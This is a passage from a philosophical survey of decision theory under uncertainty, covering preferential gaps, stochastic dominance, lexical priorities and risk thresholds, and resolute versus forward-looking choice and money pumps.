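| Regular box | Beach holiday | Skiing trip |

The larger box stochastically dominates the regular one. Both give a 50% chance of something at least as good as the skiing trip and a 50% chance of something at least as good as the beach holiday, but only the larger box gives any chance of either trip with $20. Every utility function in the agent's set also gives the larger box a higher expected utility, whichever trip it ranks higher, because both boxes offer the same chances of each trip and the larger box adds $20. Prospectism is Hare's name for the view that the agent must choose the larger box when all the functions agree in this way.

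Reasoning about heads and tails separately leads to a different answer. If the coin landed heads, the agent is choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach, and it prefers neither. If the coin landed tails, the choice is between the beach with $20 and skiing, and again it prefers neither. The agent therefore knows for certain that, whichever way the coin landed, it does not prefer the contents of the larger box to those of the regular box, and on this reasoning it may take either box.

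### The case for taking either box

Schoenfield argues that maximising expected value is worth doing only because it helps people get what they actually value. Schoenfield says a theory has an "expected-value fetish" if it requires someone to choose one option over another when they are certain that neither will turn out better. A doctor whose only job is to improve a patient's health should not recommend spinach over kale if she knows that neither is healthier.

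Schoenfield applies this to a donor who has a preference gap between paying for free meals and paying for an arts programme in a poor school. She must deliver the cash by car, but has forgotten which charity's office is to the east and which is to the west. She sees a man carrying a heavy suitcase eastwards, and could give him a lift if she went that way. Every function in her set ranks going east above going west, but Schoenfield concludes that she may go west.

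Many people feel that she should help the man. Schoenfield replies that intuitions about the case differ, and that going west might reveal a bad character without being the wrong choice. Real donors are also rarely certain that neither charity is better. If the two might be equally good, or one might be better but the donor can't tell which, then the lift should settle the choice. People may be carrying that habit over to a case where it doesn't apply.

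Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended the same permission in 2014 by analogy with the familiar rule that an agent may take an option that does at least as well as every alternative in every state. They think the same should hold for an option that never does worse than any alternative, even if some outcomes cannot be ranked. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody objects that the analogy fails when outcomes are unranked, because options that are unranked in every state may still differ in the chances they give, while options that are equally good in every state are alike in everything that matters.

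Doody nevertheless thinks prospectism is too demanding, and changes the choice to show why. The agent can now pay $2.50 for the larger box or roll a die for free. If the die lands on 1, the agent gets the regular box, and otherwise the larger one.

| | Die lands on 1 | Die lands on 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $2.50 | One trip and $17.50 | One trip and $17.50 |
| Roll the die | The other trip | The same trip and $20 |

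Rolling the die never leads to a result the agent likes less than what paying would have given it, and it has a 5 in 6 chance of leading to a better one. Yet if the agent values small sums linearly, prospectism requires it to pay, because both options give equal chances of the two trips, and paying comes with $17.50 while rolling comes with an average of $16.67.

Rolling looks attractive in the example partly because the potential loss of money is easy to miss. When the die lands on 1, the agent gives up $17.50 and swaps one trip for the other. Because of the gap between the trips, the agent doesn't disprefer this result overall, but it still loses the money. If we count only money, rolling saves $2.50 five times in six and costs $17.50 once in six, for an average loss of 83 cents.

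Those who think the agent may take either box also need a general rule for choosing. Schoenfield suggests starting from one that Hare described, though Hare himself preferred prospectism. Roughly, the rule lets the agent use a different function from its set in each state, within certain limits. If the agent uses a function that favours the beach for heads and one that favours skiing for tails, the regular box ranks higher, so the agent may take it.

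### The case for taking the $20

Hare's own argument is that any reason an agent who doesn't know what is in the boxes can give for taking the regular box applies equally to the larger one. Each has a 50% chance of holding a skiing trip, and each certainly holds a good holiday. The $20 is a reason to take the larger box, and no reason to take the regular box balances it. Schoenfield replies that the donor might say she is going west to help whichever charity is there. But she can say the same about going east, so this doesn't explain why she would choose one direction over the other.

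Wlodek Rabinowicz and others reach Hare's conclusion from the principle that it shouldn't matter which outcome goes with heads and which with tails, as long as the chances stay the same. The regular box is then exactly as good as a box with skiing on heads and the beach on tails. However the coin landed, the larger box holds the same trip as this second box plus $20, so it is better than the second box and therefore better than the regular one. Opponents reject the principle. They think it matters which outcome goes with which state, because this determines which outcomes the agent is choosing between.

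Francis and Gustafsson answer two arguments for the opponents' view. One is that an agent may always adopt the attitudes it knows it would have if fully informed. A fully informed agent would not prefer the larger box, so an uninformed one need not prefer it either. They reply with a case in which both boxes contain a skiing trip and a coin toss determines which of them also contains $20. The agent knows that it would not be indifferent between the boxes if fully informed, yet it should be indifferent now. Anyone who relies on this argument must therefore explain why the agent may adopt its informed self's lack of preference but not its lack of indifference.

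The other argument, from Schoenfield, is that final outcomes are what count. Francis and Gustafsson accept this, but they think that what counts about an outcome is whatever makes it attractive. Suppose that one gamble makes someone a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. A second makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, and pays an extra $1 either way. If law pays $50,000 more than poetry, the first gamble pays $49,999 more on heads and the second pays $50,001 more on tails. Both give her the same chance of a fulfilling career, but the second is better for her pay, so if she cares about the outcomes themselves, she has reason to prefer it.

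A defender of state-by-state reasoning might prefer to count a state as neutral whenever the agent has no preference between the outcomes there. That leads naturally to a stricter rule: if one gamble never does worse than another and sometimes does better, the agent must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson show that this rule produces a cycle. Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A, and suppose that the agent has a gap between B and each of them. Three states are equally likely:

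| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble gives a better outcome than the second in state 1, and the agent has no preference between their outcomes in the other two states. The stricter rule therefore requires the agent to prefer the first gamble to the second. It likewise requires the agent to prefer the second to the third because of state 2, and the third to the first because of state 3. But all three gambles give the same chances of the same outcomes, so the agent should be indifferent between them.

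Doody also rejects the stricter rule because of such cycles, which is consistent with holding that the agent may take either box. The weaker rule permits the agent to trade in a circle but never requires it to. However, someone who keeps only the weaker rule can't defend it by saying that states in which the agent has no preference don't matter, since that reasoning supports the stricter rule equally well.

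### The coin-flip argument

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that the agent must take the $20. They call an agent coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if it doesn't care which of them goes with heads and which with tails. They make three assumptions:

- Transitivity holds for preferences and indifference, even if the agent has gaps.
- The agent can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. This is Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for gambles laid out by states.
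- If one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, the agent is coin-flip indifferent between them.

The third assumption doesn't apply directly to an apple and an orange, since each may be better in some respect. But it does apply to an apple and poison, and to an orange and poison. Imagine three equally likely states, the first two of which will stand for heads and tails:

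| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 both give an orange in state 2, so the agent can ignore that state. In the other two states, the gambles swap an apple and poison, so the agent is indifferent between them.
2. Gambles 2 and 3 both give an apple in state 3 and otherwise swap poison and an orange. The agent is indifferent between them too.
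3. Gambles 3 and 4 both give an orange in state 1 and otherwise swap poison and an apple, so the agent is again indifferent.
4. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give poison in state 3, so it can ignore that state. It is therefore indifferent between an apple on heads with an orange on tails and the reverse.
5. Now improve each fruit in the reversed gamble, so that it gives a better orange on heads and a better apple on tails. The agent prefers this to the unimproved version, since it does better in both states.
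6. By transitivity, it also prefers the improved gamble to the original one, with an apple on heads and an orange on tails.

The original gamble and the improved one have the same structure as the two boxes, so the agent must take the $20.

Doody had reached this conclusion with a similar argument about two buttons. The agent gets the skiing trip on heads if it pushes the first button and on tails if it doesn't. It gets the beach holiday on tails if it pushes the second button and on heads if it doesn't. The agent has no reason to care about either button, so it should be indifferent between pushing both, which gives skiing on heads and the beach on tails, and pushing neither, which gives the reverse. Unlike Francis and Gustafsson's argument, this one assumes that each trip is worth as much to the agent whether or not it also gets the other. It needs that assumption because pushing only the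 first button gives the agent both trips on heads and nothing on tails.

Someone who thinks the agent may take either box must reject one of the three assumptions. Defenders of the Allais choices already reject the sure-thing principle, so the argument won't persuade them. Doody recommends that people who reason state by state give up transitivity, and grants that this may expose them to money pumps. That risk is a serious drawback when the benefit is only being permitted to leave $20 in a box.

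Critics could instead reject the third assumption because it nearly assumes the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the doubts about stochastic dominance concerned only outcomes that the agent can't compare, and their assumption doesn't involve such outcomes. If the assumption failed for an apple and poison, an agent could care whether it won the apple on heads or tails of a fair coin, and hardly any reasoning with chances would be left.

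An agent can be indifferent to which side of a coin gives an apple and which gives poison, and still be unable to rank the apple against an orange. A subtler worry is that this indifference requires a definite amount by which the agent prefers the apple to poison. There would be a similar amount for the orange, and comparing the two would rank the fruits. But these amounts need not lie on a single scale. Suppose two utility functions score the apple at (10, 0), the orange at (0, 10) and poison at (−5, −5). The apple then beats poison by (15, 5) and the orange beats it by (5, 15). Swapping the sides of the coin makes no difference on either function, but the functions disagree about which fruit is better, so the agent still can't rank them.

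## The view that some outcomes have absolute priority over others

An agent with a preferential gap has no exact rate at which it would trade one good for another. A different agent may refuse to trade at any rate because it always puts one of the goods first. This second agent can rank every pair of lotteries, so it satisfies completeness, but it violates continuity, the axiom that an agent is always indifferent between a middling outcome and some lottery over a better and a worse one.

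### Lives before headaches

One good has lexical priority over another if no amount of the lesser good can make up for any loss of the greater. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter affects the order of two words only if their first letters match. In the standard example, preventing one death comes before preventing any number of mild headaches. Martin Smith (2025) notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that Judith Jarvis Thomson called this principle "obviously true".

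When outcomes are certain, the agent can easily follow this ranking by choosing the outcome with fewer deaths or, if deaths are equal, the one with fewer headaches. Its preferences are complete and transitive, so no series of trades that it strictly prefers can return it to where it started.

The best case for such priorities comes from absolute prohibitions. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If small benefits could add up to a justification, then some number of mildly entertained spectators would justify framing a man for murder, although none of them gains anything comparable to what he loses. Requiring more spectators doesn't remove the problem, because the objection is that no number should be enough. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives examples that concern goods as well as prohibitions. Derek Parfit,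 for instance, suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could compensate for the loss of Mozart's music.

### Ordered lists of utilities

If avoiding a death has absolute priority over avoiding a headache, preferences over lotteries violate continuity. A lottery between no headache and a death is worse than a certain headache if it includes any chance of death, and better if it includes none, so no probability of death makes the lottery and the headache equally bad.

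Giving a death a utility of minus infinity would keep a single utility scale, but it would ignore differences in the risk of death. Smith gives the example of a doctor who must choose among three drugs for an otherwise fatal disease. The drugs have a 20%, a 1% and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected utility and the doctor may use any of them.

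The mathematician Melvin Hausner solved this problem in 1954 by replacing the single number with an ordered list. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). To evaluate a lottery, the agent averages each term separately. It compares lotteries by the first term and uses the second only to break ties. The drugs now score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor must use the safest one.

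Without continuity, the axioms of expected utility theory are completeness, transitivity and independence. In *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) state the theorem that, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy these three axioms if and only if some finite list of expected utilities, compared term by term, represents them.

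They also sketch a geometric proof. Each lottery is a point whose coordinates are its probabilities, and an arrow runs from each lottery to every lottery the agent prefers to it. By independence, only an arrow's direction matters, not where it starts. Some utility function then never falls along any arrow and rises along at least one, and this function is the first term. If it stays level along some arrows, we repeat the step for those arrows alone to find the second term, and so on. Each step removes at least one dimension, so n outcomes never need more than n − 1 terms.

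Of Gustafsson's arguments, only the near-pump for continuity threatens lexical preferences.

### How tiny risks take over

Suppose an agent's friend has a headache, and a short drive to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), where the first number counts deaths and has absolute priority over the second, which counts headaches. The agent must therefore stay at home. It would have to do so even if the drive could cure a billion headaches.

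The lesser good therefore matters only in exact ties, which hardly ever occur. Going out and staying at home both carry a small risk of a fatal accident, and the two risks are very unlikely to be equal, so the agent picks the safer option regardless of the headache. Blume and colleagues describe an investor who minimises her chance of bankruptcy and considers her expected wealth only to break ties. She would prefer a 0.9999% chance of bankruptcy with $10 otherwise to a 1% chance of bankruptcy with $10 million otherwise.

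Giving absolute priority to a supreme good has similar results. Huemer points out that almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if given enough training and money. A donor who puts masterpieces first should therefore spend everything on art before helping people whose lives are barely worth living.

This behaviour may be acceptable where the higher-priority good should control every choice. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes lexical utilities for AI systems that must obey a shutdown instruction. But most people who would never sacrifice a life to relieve headaches are willing to drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, even though driving carries a small risk of death.

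### Ignoring small risks

If an absolutist applied the priority only when the greater loss is certain, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. The usual solution is to set a probability threshold. The agent ignores any risk below it and gives absolute priority to avoiding risks above it.

Suppose a judge may never punish an innocent person but may ignore risks below 1%. She has 200 unrelated cases, and each defendant has a 0.5% chance of being innocent. If convictions do enough good, the threshold allows her to convict in each case. The chance that she punishes at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If she had to decide all 200 cases at once, the same threshold would forbid her to convict everyone. It would forbid convicting even three defendants together, because their combined risk is about 1.5%.

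This repair gives up a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where the acts interfere with each other, as when cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off. The convictions don't interfere with each other in this way.

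A threshold also violates independence, which lexical preferences satisfy. Suppose a treatment cures a headache but has a 1.5% chance of killing the patient. An agent that ignores risks below 1% prefers to keep the headache. Now suppose that the headache will go away by itself if a coin lands tails, and that the agent must decide before the toss whether to use the treatment if it lands heads. The overall risk of death is now 0.75%, so the agent plans to use the treatment. Once the coin lands heads, the risk is 1.5% again and the agent no longer wants to use it. Gustafsson's ticket pump exploits this kind of reversal.

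### The exchange over thresholds

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith started the recent debate with *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Killing him is absolutely wrong if he is innocent, but he may be causing the avalanche on purpose. Suppose it is permissible to shoot him if the chance that he is innocent is below some threshold. If a second skier threatens another group, the chance that each skier is innocent may be just below the threshold, while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it. It is then permissible to shoot either skier but not both.

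The doctrine of double effect, which absolutely forbids only intended harm to the innocent, doesn't avoid the problem. Even if people usually know what they intend, someone who intends to shoot the skier still doesn't know whether the skier is innocent.

A defender of thresholds could apply them to whole sequences of acts, so that the judge could convict two defendants but not a third. Huemer objects that no large society could have a criminal justice system under such a rule. Even if the risk in each trial were only a thousandth of the 1% threshold, a million convictions would almost certainly include an innocent person. If each juror counts only the risks from her own past verdicts, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. A jury that has convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty where another jury needs only 95%.

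Alternatively, the threshold could limit the risk to each individual. The judge may then convict all 200 defendants, because none has more than a 0.5% chance of being punished unjustly. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways, each of which saves many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Under a 10% threshold for each individual, he may not shoot the man but may have the computer destroy a city, since each resident faces only a 10% risk. This seems a decisive objection to an individual limit alone. A defender could add a limit on total harm, but that brings back the problem of sequences.

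Thresholds also seem arbitrary, since it is unclear why a 28% chance of wrongdoing should be absolutely forbidden if a 27% chance is fine. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. In its example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is better than anything that isn't a duty, and breaking one is worse.

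| | He promised | He didn't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | Infinitely good | 5 |
| Go to the game | Infinitely bad | 20 |

Let p be the chance that he promised. Painting has a chance p of a result worth at least 20, and the game has a chance 1 − p. Painting is also at least as likely as the game to reach every other level, so it dominates the game exactly when p is at least 50%, in which case he must help his friend.

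This threshold isn't arbitrary, but it depends on treating a kept promise as infinitely good. If keeping the promise were worth only 5 and breaking it were still infinitely bad, painting would dominate only if he were certain he had promised. A threshold of 50% also seems far too high when the possible wrong is killing an innocent person. Tarsney also replies to the problem of combined acts, but calls this reply intuitively imperfect.

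### What counts as one risk

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends lexical theories by ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes. But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical pills, of which ten are poisonous and the rest cure headaches. Suppose the agent ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 5 million. Handing someone a random pill has a 1 in a million chance of poisoning them, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisonous pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of only 1 in 10 million, so the agent ignores them all. If each harmless pill also counts separately, the agent ignores every outcome.

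Lee-Stronach avoids that last result by ignoring only outcomes that are improbable compared with the most likely one, but Smith shows that describing the outcomes in more detail can still change the agent's choice. He instead proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation. If a sober driver with a working car had a fatal crash on a short trip, something unusual must have happened, such as brake failure. Picking a poisonous pill at random needs no such explanation, however few of the pills are poisonous. The agent may therefore drive to the pharmacy but may not hand over a pill from the pile. Smith thinks that this also weakens the argument that people who cross a road for a dropped banknote accept the same gamble as a lottery with death as a prize.

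Smith's proposal has its own strange results. The agent may take a 1 in 100 million risk of killing someone on the road, but may not give someone a pill from a pile of a billion in which one is poisonous, although that risk is ten times smaller. Abnormality also doesn't accumulate as probability does. The outcome that at least one of several accidents happens is only as abnormal as the least abnormal accident. If each of 200 acts has a 0.5% risk that is abnormal enough to ignore, the agent may also ignore the 63% chance that at least one of them ends badly. The proposal thus avoids the conflict between single acts and combinations by letting the agent disregard a probable disaster. Smith admits that ignoring probable outcomes is troubling, and suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high.

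### Very large but finite utilities

Huemer would give up lexical priority and assign the graver consideration a large but finite weight W, so that a chance p that it applies has the weight p × W. Continuity and independence then both hold. If a death is as bad as 10 million headaches, a 1 in 100 million risk of death is as bad as a tenth of a headache, and the agent may drive to the pharmacy. This also solves the judge's problem. The expected harm of 200 convictions is 200 times that of one, so if the benefit of each conviction justifies its risk, all the benefits together justify all the risks.

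If a death is W times as bad as a headache, for some finite W, then more than W headaches are worse than a death, even when both are certain. A larger W raises the number of headaches needed, but only up to a limit. If a drive that cures one headache is worth a one in 100 million chance of causing a death, W must be less than 100 million, so 100 million headaches must be worse than a death. An absolutist who allows the drive can't easily dismiss this conclusion, because if 100 million people each make such a drive, they prevent 100 million headaches and cause one death on average.

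A different finite approach limits how bad minor harms can be in total. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn consider this more promising than treating lives as infinitely important, because it allows sensible tradeoffs between minor harms and risks to life. In Smith's illustration, the first headache has a badness of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, so the total never reaches 2. If a death has a badness of 20 million, a certain death is worse than any number of headaches, and so is any risk of death above 1 in 10 million, but smaller risks can be worth taking. The drive has an expected badness of 0.2, so it is worth making to cure a single headache.

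This approach keeps the absolutist's ranking of certain outcomes and all the axioms of expected utility. But Smith objects that it values different people's wellbeing differently. If three other people already have headaches, curing the friend's reduces the total badness by only 1/8, so the drive is no longer worth the risk, even though the friend is in just as much pain as before. The badness added by each further headache could shrink more slowly, but as long as the total has a limit, the drive won't be worth the risk when enough other people have headaches.

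## Whether a choice may depend on chances and offers already past

Hammond's theorem and Gustafsson's money pumps both assume forward-looking choice, the principle that an agent's choice at each point should depend only on what can still happen. Someone who rejects this principle can keep the common Allais preferences, or preferential gaps, without paying for something they could have had for free. But chances that came to nothing, and offers refused long ago, may then affect what the agent should do now. Defenders and critics of expected utility theory disagree about this principle more than about any of the axioms.

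### One agent at two moments

Consider an agent that squares chances, as in Buchak's example, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. It faces the Allais tree in which the 89% branch pays $1 million. With probability 11% it instead reaches a choice between a sure million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. How it scores the two plans depends on when it scores them:

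| | Take the sure million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.9901 |
| At the choice point | 1 | 1.65 |

At the start, the 1% risk of nothing outweighs the 10% chance of $5 million. At the choice point the chance of $5 million has risen to 10/11, and even after squaring it keeps a weight of 0.83. (In the other Allais tree, where the 89% branch pays nothing, this agent prefers to gamble at both moments, so it has no difficulty there.)

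A naive agent adopts the plan that looks best without asking whether it will carry it out. Here it plans to take the million but gambles when it reaches the choice point, and an exploiter can take advantage of this. Suppose every $1,000 counts as 0.001 of utility and the agent holds a ticket that gives it the gamble if it reaches the choice point. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to replace the gamble with a sure million for $5,000. The agent accepts, since 0.995 is more than 0.9901. If it then reaches the choice point, it pays another $5,000 to get the gamble back. It ends up with what the original ticket would have paid, minus $10,000 if it reached the choice point and $5,000 if it didn't.

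A sophisticated agent predicts that it will gamble, so it turns down the first of those swaps. But it will pay up to $9,900 to anyone who offers to bind it to the sure million, even though it could have the million without paying by taking it when the time came.

A resolute agent plans to take the million and takes it. It pays nobody and, judged from the start, does best of the three. It loses only at the choice point, where it turns down a gamble it would value at 1.65 if there had been no earlier draw. A second agent with the same tastes and options, but no history, would gamble.

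### Paying not to know

In the same tree, a sophisticated agent would pay to avoid free information. Suppose the Allais gambles A and B are settled by a draw from 100 tickets, and their payoffs differ only on tickets 1 to 11. The agent can choose between the gambles now, or first learn whether the winning ticket is one of those eleven. If it chooses now, it takes A, which has a score of 1. If it waits and learns that the ticket is among the eleven, it will choose B, and on the other tickets its choice makes no difference. Waiting is therefore equivalent to choosing B, which has a score of 0.9901, so the agent would pay up to $9,900 to avoid the information.

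The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information. It could ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway. If it instead makes the best choice after each possible piece of news, its expected utility, averaged over all the possible news, stays the same or rises. That step relies on independence, because it assumes that the best choices after each piece of news together make the best plan.

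Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that the problem extends beyond one formula. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers Y's mixture with some third lottery to X's mixture with it. If it must choose between X and Y before learning which branch it is in, it picks Y and gets the mixture it prefers. If it learns first, it picks X and gets the mixture it likes less. So any agent that violates independence in this way, and chooses by looking forward, will sometimes prefer to choose without that information.

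The risk-weighting agent in the Allais tree pays to avoid partial information, but it need not want to avoid all information. If it could learn the exact ticket before choosing, it would take A on ticket 1 and B on tickets 2 to 11. It would then be certain of at least a million, with a 10% chance of five million, for a score of 1.01. Dillenberger (2009), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, cites a proof by Edward Schlee that for rank-dependent agents, complete information is never worth less than no information.

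Buchak accepts that her theory permits this and defends it. Even accurate evidence can leave someone worse off than she would have been without it. Here the news leads the agent to gamble, and if ticket 1 is drawn, the agent gets nothing instead of a million. Someone who gives extra weight to bad possibilities may reasonably give extra weight to this possibility too.

This explains why the agent would decline the news at the start. It is less convincing about what happens afterwards, because once the agent has heard the news, it is glad to know and wants to gamble. The agent's own later choice is what threatens its plan. A resolute agent has no such reason to avoid the news, since it could listen and still take the million. Aversion to free information therefore comes from combining risk-weighted preferences with forward-looking choice, and someone who finds this aversion absurd could give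 up either one.

### The case for resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen, who introduced the term "resolute choice", defended it by pointing to the losses that sophisticated agents incur. He argued that an agent that can keep to its plans does better by its own standards than one that pays to restrict its later choices.

Machina gave a different defence in 1989, arguing that a risk the agent has borne still matters to its choice even though the risked outcome did not occur. Critics of non-expected-utility preferences have the agent evaluate its remaining options as though the rest of the decision tree had never existed. This assumes that the value of one branch is separate from what the others held, which an agent that violates independence denies.

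Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, points out that resolute choice is hard in practice because what the agent should do today depends on everything that might have happened to it but didn't. Machina answered that old risks may stop mattering once their influence has faded.

Wakker also found that the agent must take account of choices it never got to make. A simplified version of his example starts with a coin toss. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent then chooses between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100. He scores the plans with the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices:

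| | Would take $40 on tails | Would gamble on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take $40 on heads | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| Gamble on heads | 23.9 | 24.2 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. The agent should now take the $40 if it would have taken the $40 on tails, because that plan guaranteed it $40, and gamble if it would have gambled on tails. Its choice therefore depends on a decision it never faced, since tails never came up. Wakker leaves open whether this dependence is a discovery about resolute choice or a reason to reject it. It seems at least a serious problem, because a person would have to settle many hypothetical decisions to make one real one.

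In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a related idea, now called updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows whichever policy, covering every situation it might meet, looks best by its original beliefs, regardless of what it later learns. In the Allais tree, such an agent with risk-weighted preferences would take the million even if it had never made a plan. This version of resolute choice does not rely on past resolutions, but the agent's choice still depends on chances that are gone.

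### How could an agent keep to its plan?

Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice sounds plausible only until someone says how it is supposed to work. At the choice point the agent would rather gamble, so a defender has to explain how and why it takes the million. He examines several accounts:

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It acts against its preference | Its preferences already cover everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational |
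| It changes its preference when it adopts the plan | If it must change its preferences to escape the loss, the original ones still look irrational |
| It becomes unable to deviate | Someone who has made a plan can still abandon it |
| It has a second-order preference for being steadfast | Its overall preferences should already include this one |
| It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it |

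A natural defence of the first account is that the agent is better off following its plan than it would have been without one. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that once the agent reaches the choice point, the alternative to following it is the gamble, which the agent prefers.

McClennen favoured something like the second account, in which a commitment changes how the agent later evaluates its options. Gustafsson writes of this account that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He adds that changing one's preferences, or removing one's ability to deviate, would be an option at the start of the tree that the original problem didn't include. An exploiter could also make that option too costly to be worth taking.

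The last account is the most attractive, because the agent never has to act against its preferences. If it values keeping to its plan, it may prefer "a million, as planned" to the gamble. Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs. Whatever made the plan a good one no longer applies at the choice point, so it would be strange to care about the plan for its own sake. He doesn't think Machina's parent, who refuses to toss her coin again, gives weight to branches that are no longer open, since fairness already explains her refusal.

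These objections are strong against an agent that cares only about money and knows it. They are weaker against Machina, who would say that the earlier draw changes the agent's preferences at the choice point. If the risk it has borne does change what it wants, taking the million isn't a sacrifice. But then the agent cares about something besides the money, and a full description of the outcomes should include it. Under that description, its preferences may satisfy independence, as in the replies that divide outcomes more finely.

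### Exploitable but not irrational

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, takes a position between the two camps. He doesn't accept that resolute choice adds an option to the tree. It would if the agent chose once and the rest followed automatically, but "a resolute agent is not a robot". The agent confirms its plan with a fresh decision at each choice point and could deviate at any point.

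He also denies that rationality requires the agent to be resolute. Whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values when it makes the decision. Self-control over time, like a good memory, is a useful ability that people have in varying degrees. Under Rabinowicz's own proposal, wise choice, the agent considers which plans it would actually carry out if it adopted them, then picks the best of those. In the Allais tree, a wise agent with enough self-control takes the million for free, while one without it pays to commit itself in advance, and on this view neither makes a mistake.

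If that is right, an agent's being open to exploitation over time doesn't prove that its preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz supports this with a case about belief. A woman expects her judgement to be worse this evening. If she then gives some claim a probability of 1/2, she now thinks it has a 3/4 chance of being true. She also thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that her evening probability will be 1/2. A bookmaker makes three offers, each of which looks fair to her at the time:

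1. For 1 unit, she gets 5 if her evening probability turns out to be 1/2.
2. For 15, she gets 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if her evening probability is anything else.
3. In the evening, if her probability is 1/2, he buys the second bet back for 10.

If her evening probability isn't 1/2, she loses 1 unit on the first bet. If it is, she gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second. She is 1 unit down either way, although she may have been right to distrust her evening judgement. She still loses even if she foresees the evening offer, provided the bookmaker adds a small reward to each bet and will make that offer whatever she does earlier.

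Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is imperfect, since an agent whose preferences stay the same expects no decline of this kind. His other comparison, to a married couple, avoids that difference. Of three goods, the wife likes y best, then x, then z, while her husband would rather have z than y. They share their property, either can trade it, and they start with x. An exploiter who charges for each swap can give her y for x, then give him z for y, then give her x for z. The couple end up with x again and less money, though neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks one person at different times can be in much the same position.

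One objection is that the couple disagree with each other, whereas the risk-weighting agent has the same utilities and the same risk function throughout. Its two verdicts on the gamble come from a single theory applied at two moments, so the conflict looks more like a defect of the theory than a quarrel between people. A defender of the theory can answer that the agent faces different lotteries at those moments and so has no reason to expect the same verdict.

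### Valuing a gamble by its stages

Everyone discussed so far has accepted reduction, and so judged a plan by its final probabilities. An agent that drops reduction can carry out its plans while considering only what lies ahead. It starts at the end of the tree and replaces each later lottery with a sure outcome it finds equally good, then evaluates the earlier stage as though those sure outcomes were the prizes. The economist Uzi Segal developed this method in 1990, and Dillenberger builds on it.

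The risk-weighting agent knows that it will gamble at the choice point, so it values that point at 1.65. At the start, it therefore faces an 11% chance of 1.65 and otherwise gets 1. It values the whole tree at 1 + 0.0121 × 0.65, or about 1.008, so it plans to gamble and then does. If it has to choose between A and B in a single stage, it still prefers A. The agent thus keeps its Allais preferences without ever abandoning a plan.

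Dropping reduction removes the conflict between plans and choices, but it lets gambles with the same final probabilities have different values. Gamble B scores 0.9901 in one stage and 1.008 in two, while in other cases the agent dislikes the extra stage. Suppose it has a 3/4 chance of $5 million and otherwise gets nothing. If it learns the result all at once, the gamble scores 1.125. If instead it wins when a first coin lands heads and gets a second toss for the same prize when it lands tails, the second toss is worth 0.5 and the whole gamble scores 0.875. The agent is still averse to partial news, and would pay not to see the first coin land even though it has nothing to decide.

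Dillenberger shows that an agent always prefers its uncertainty to be resolved all at once if and only if its preference for a risky lottery over a sure prize never reverses when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Such agents can still show the common Allais patterns, because those start with a preference for the sure prize. They also always value complete information at least as highly as any other information. A risk-weighting agent belongs to this group only if it maximises expected utility.

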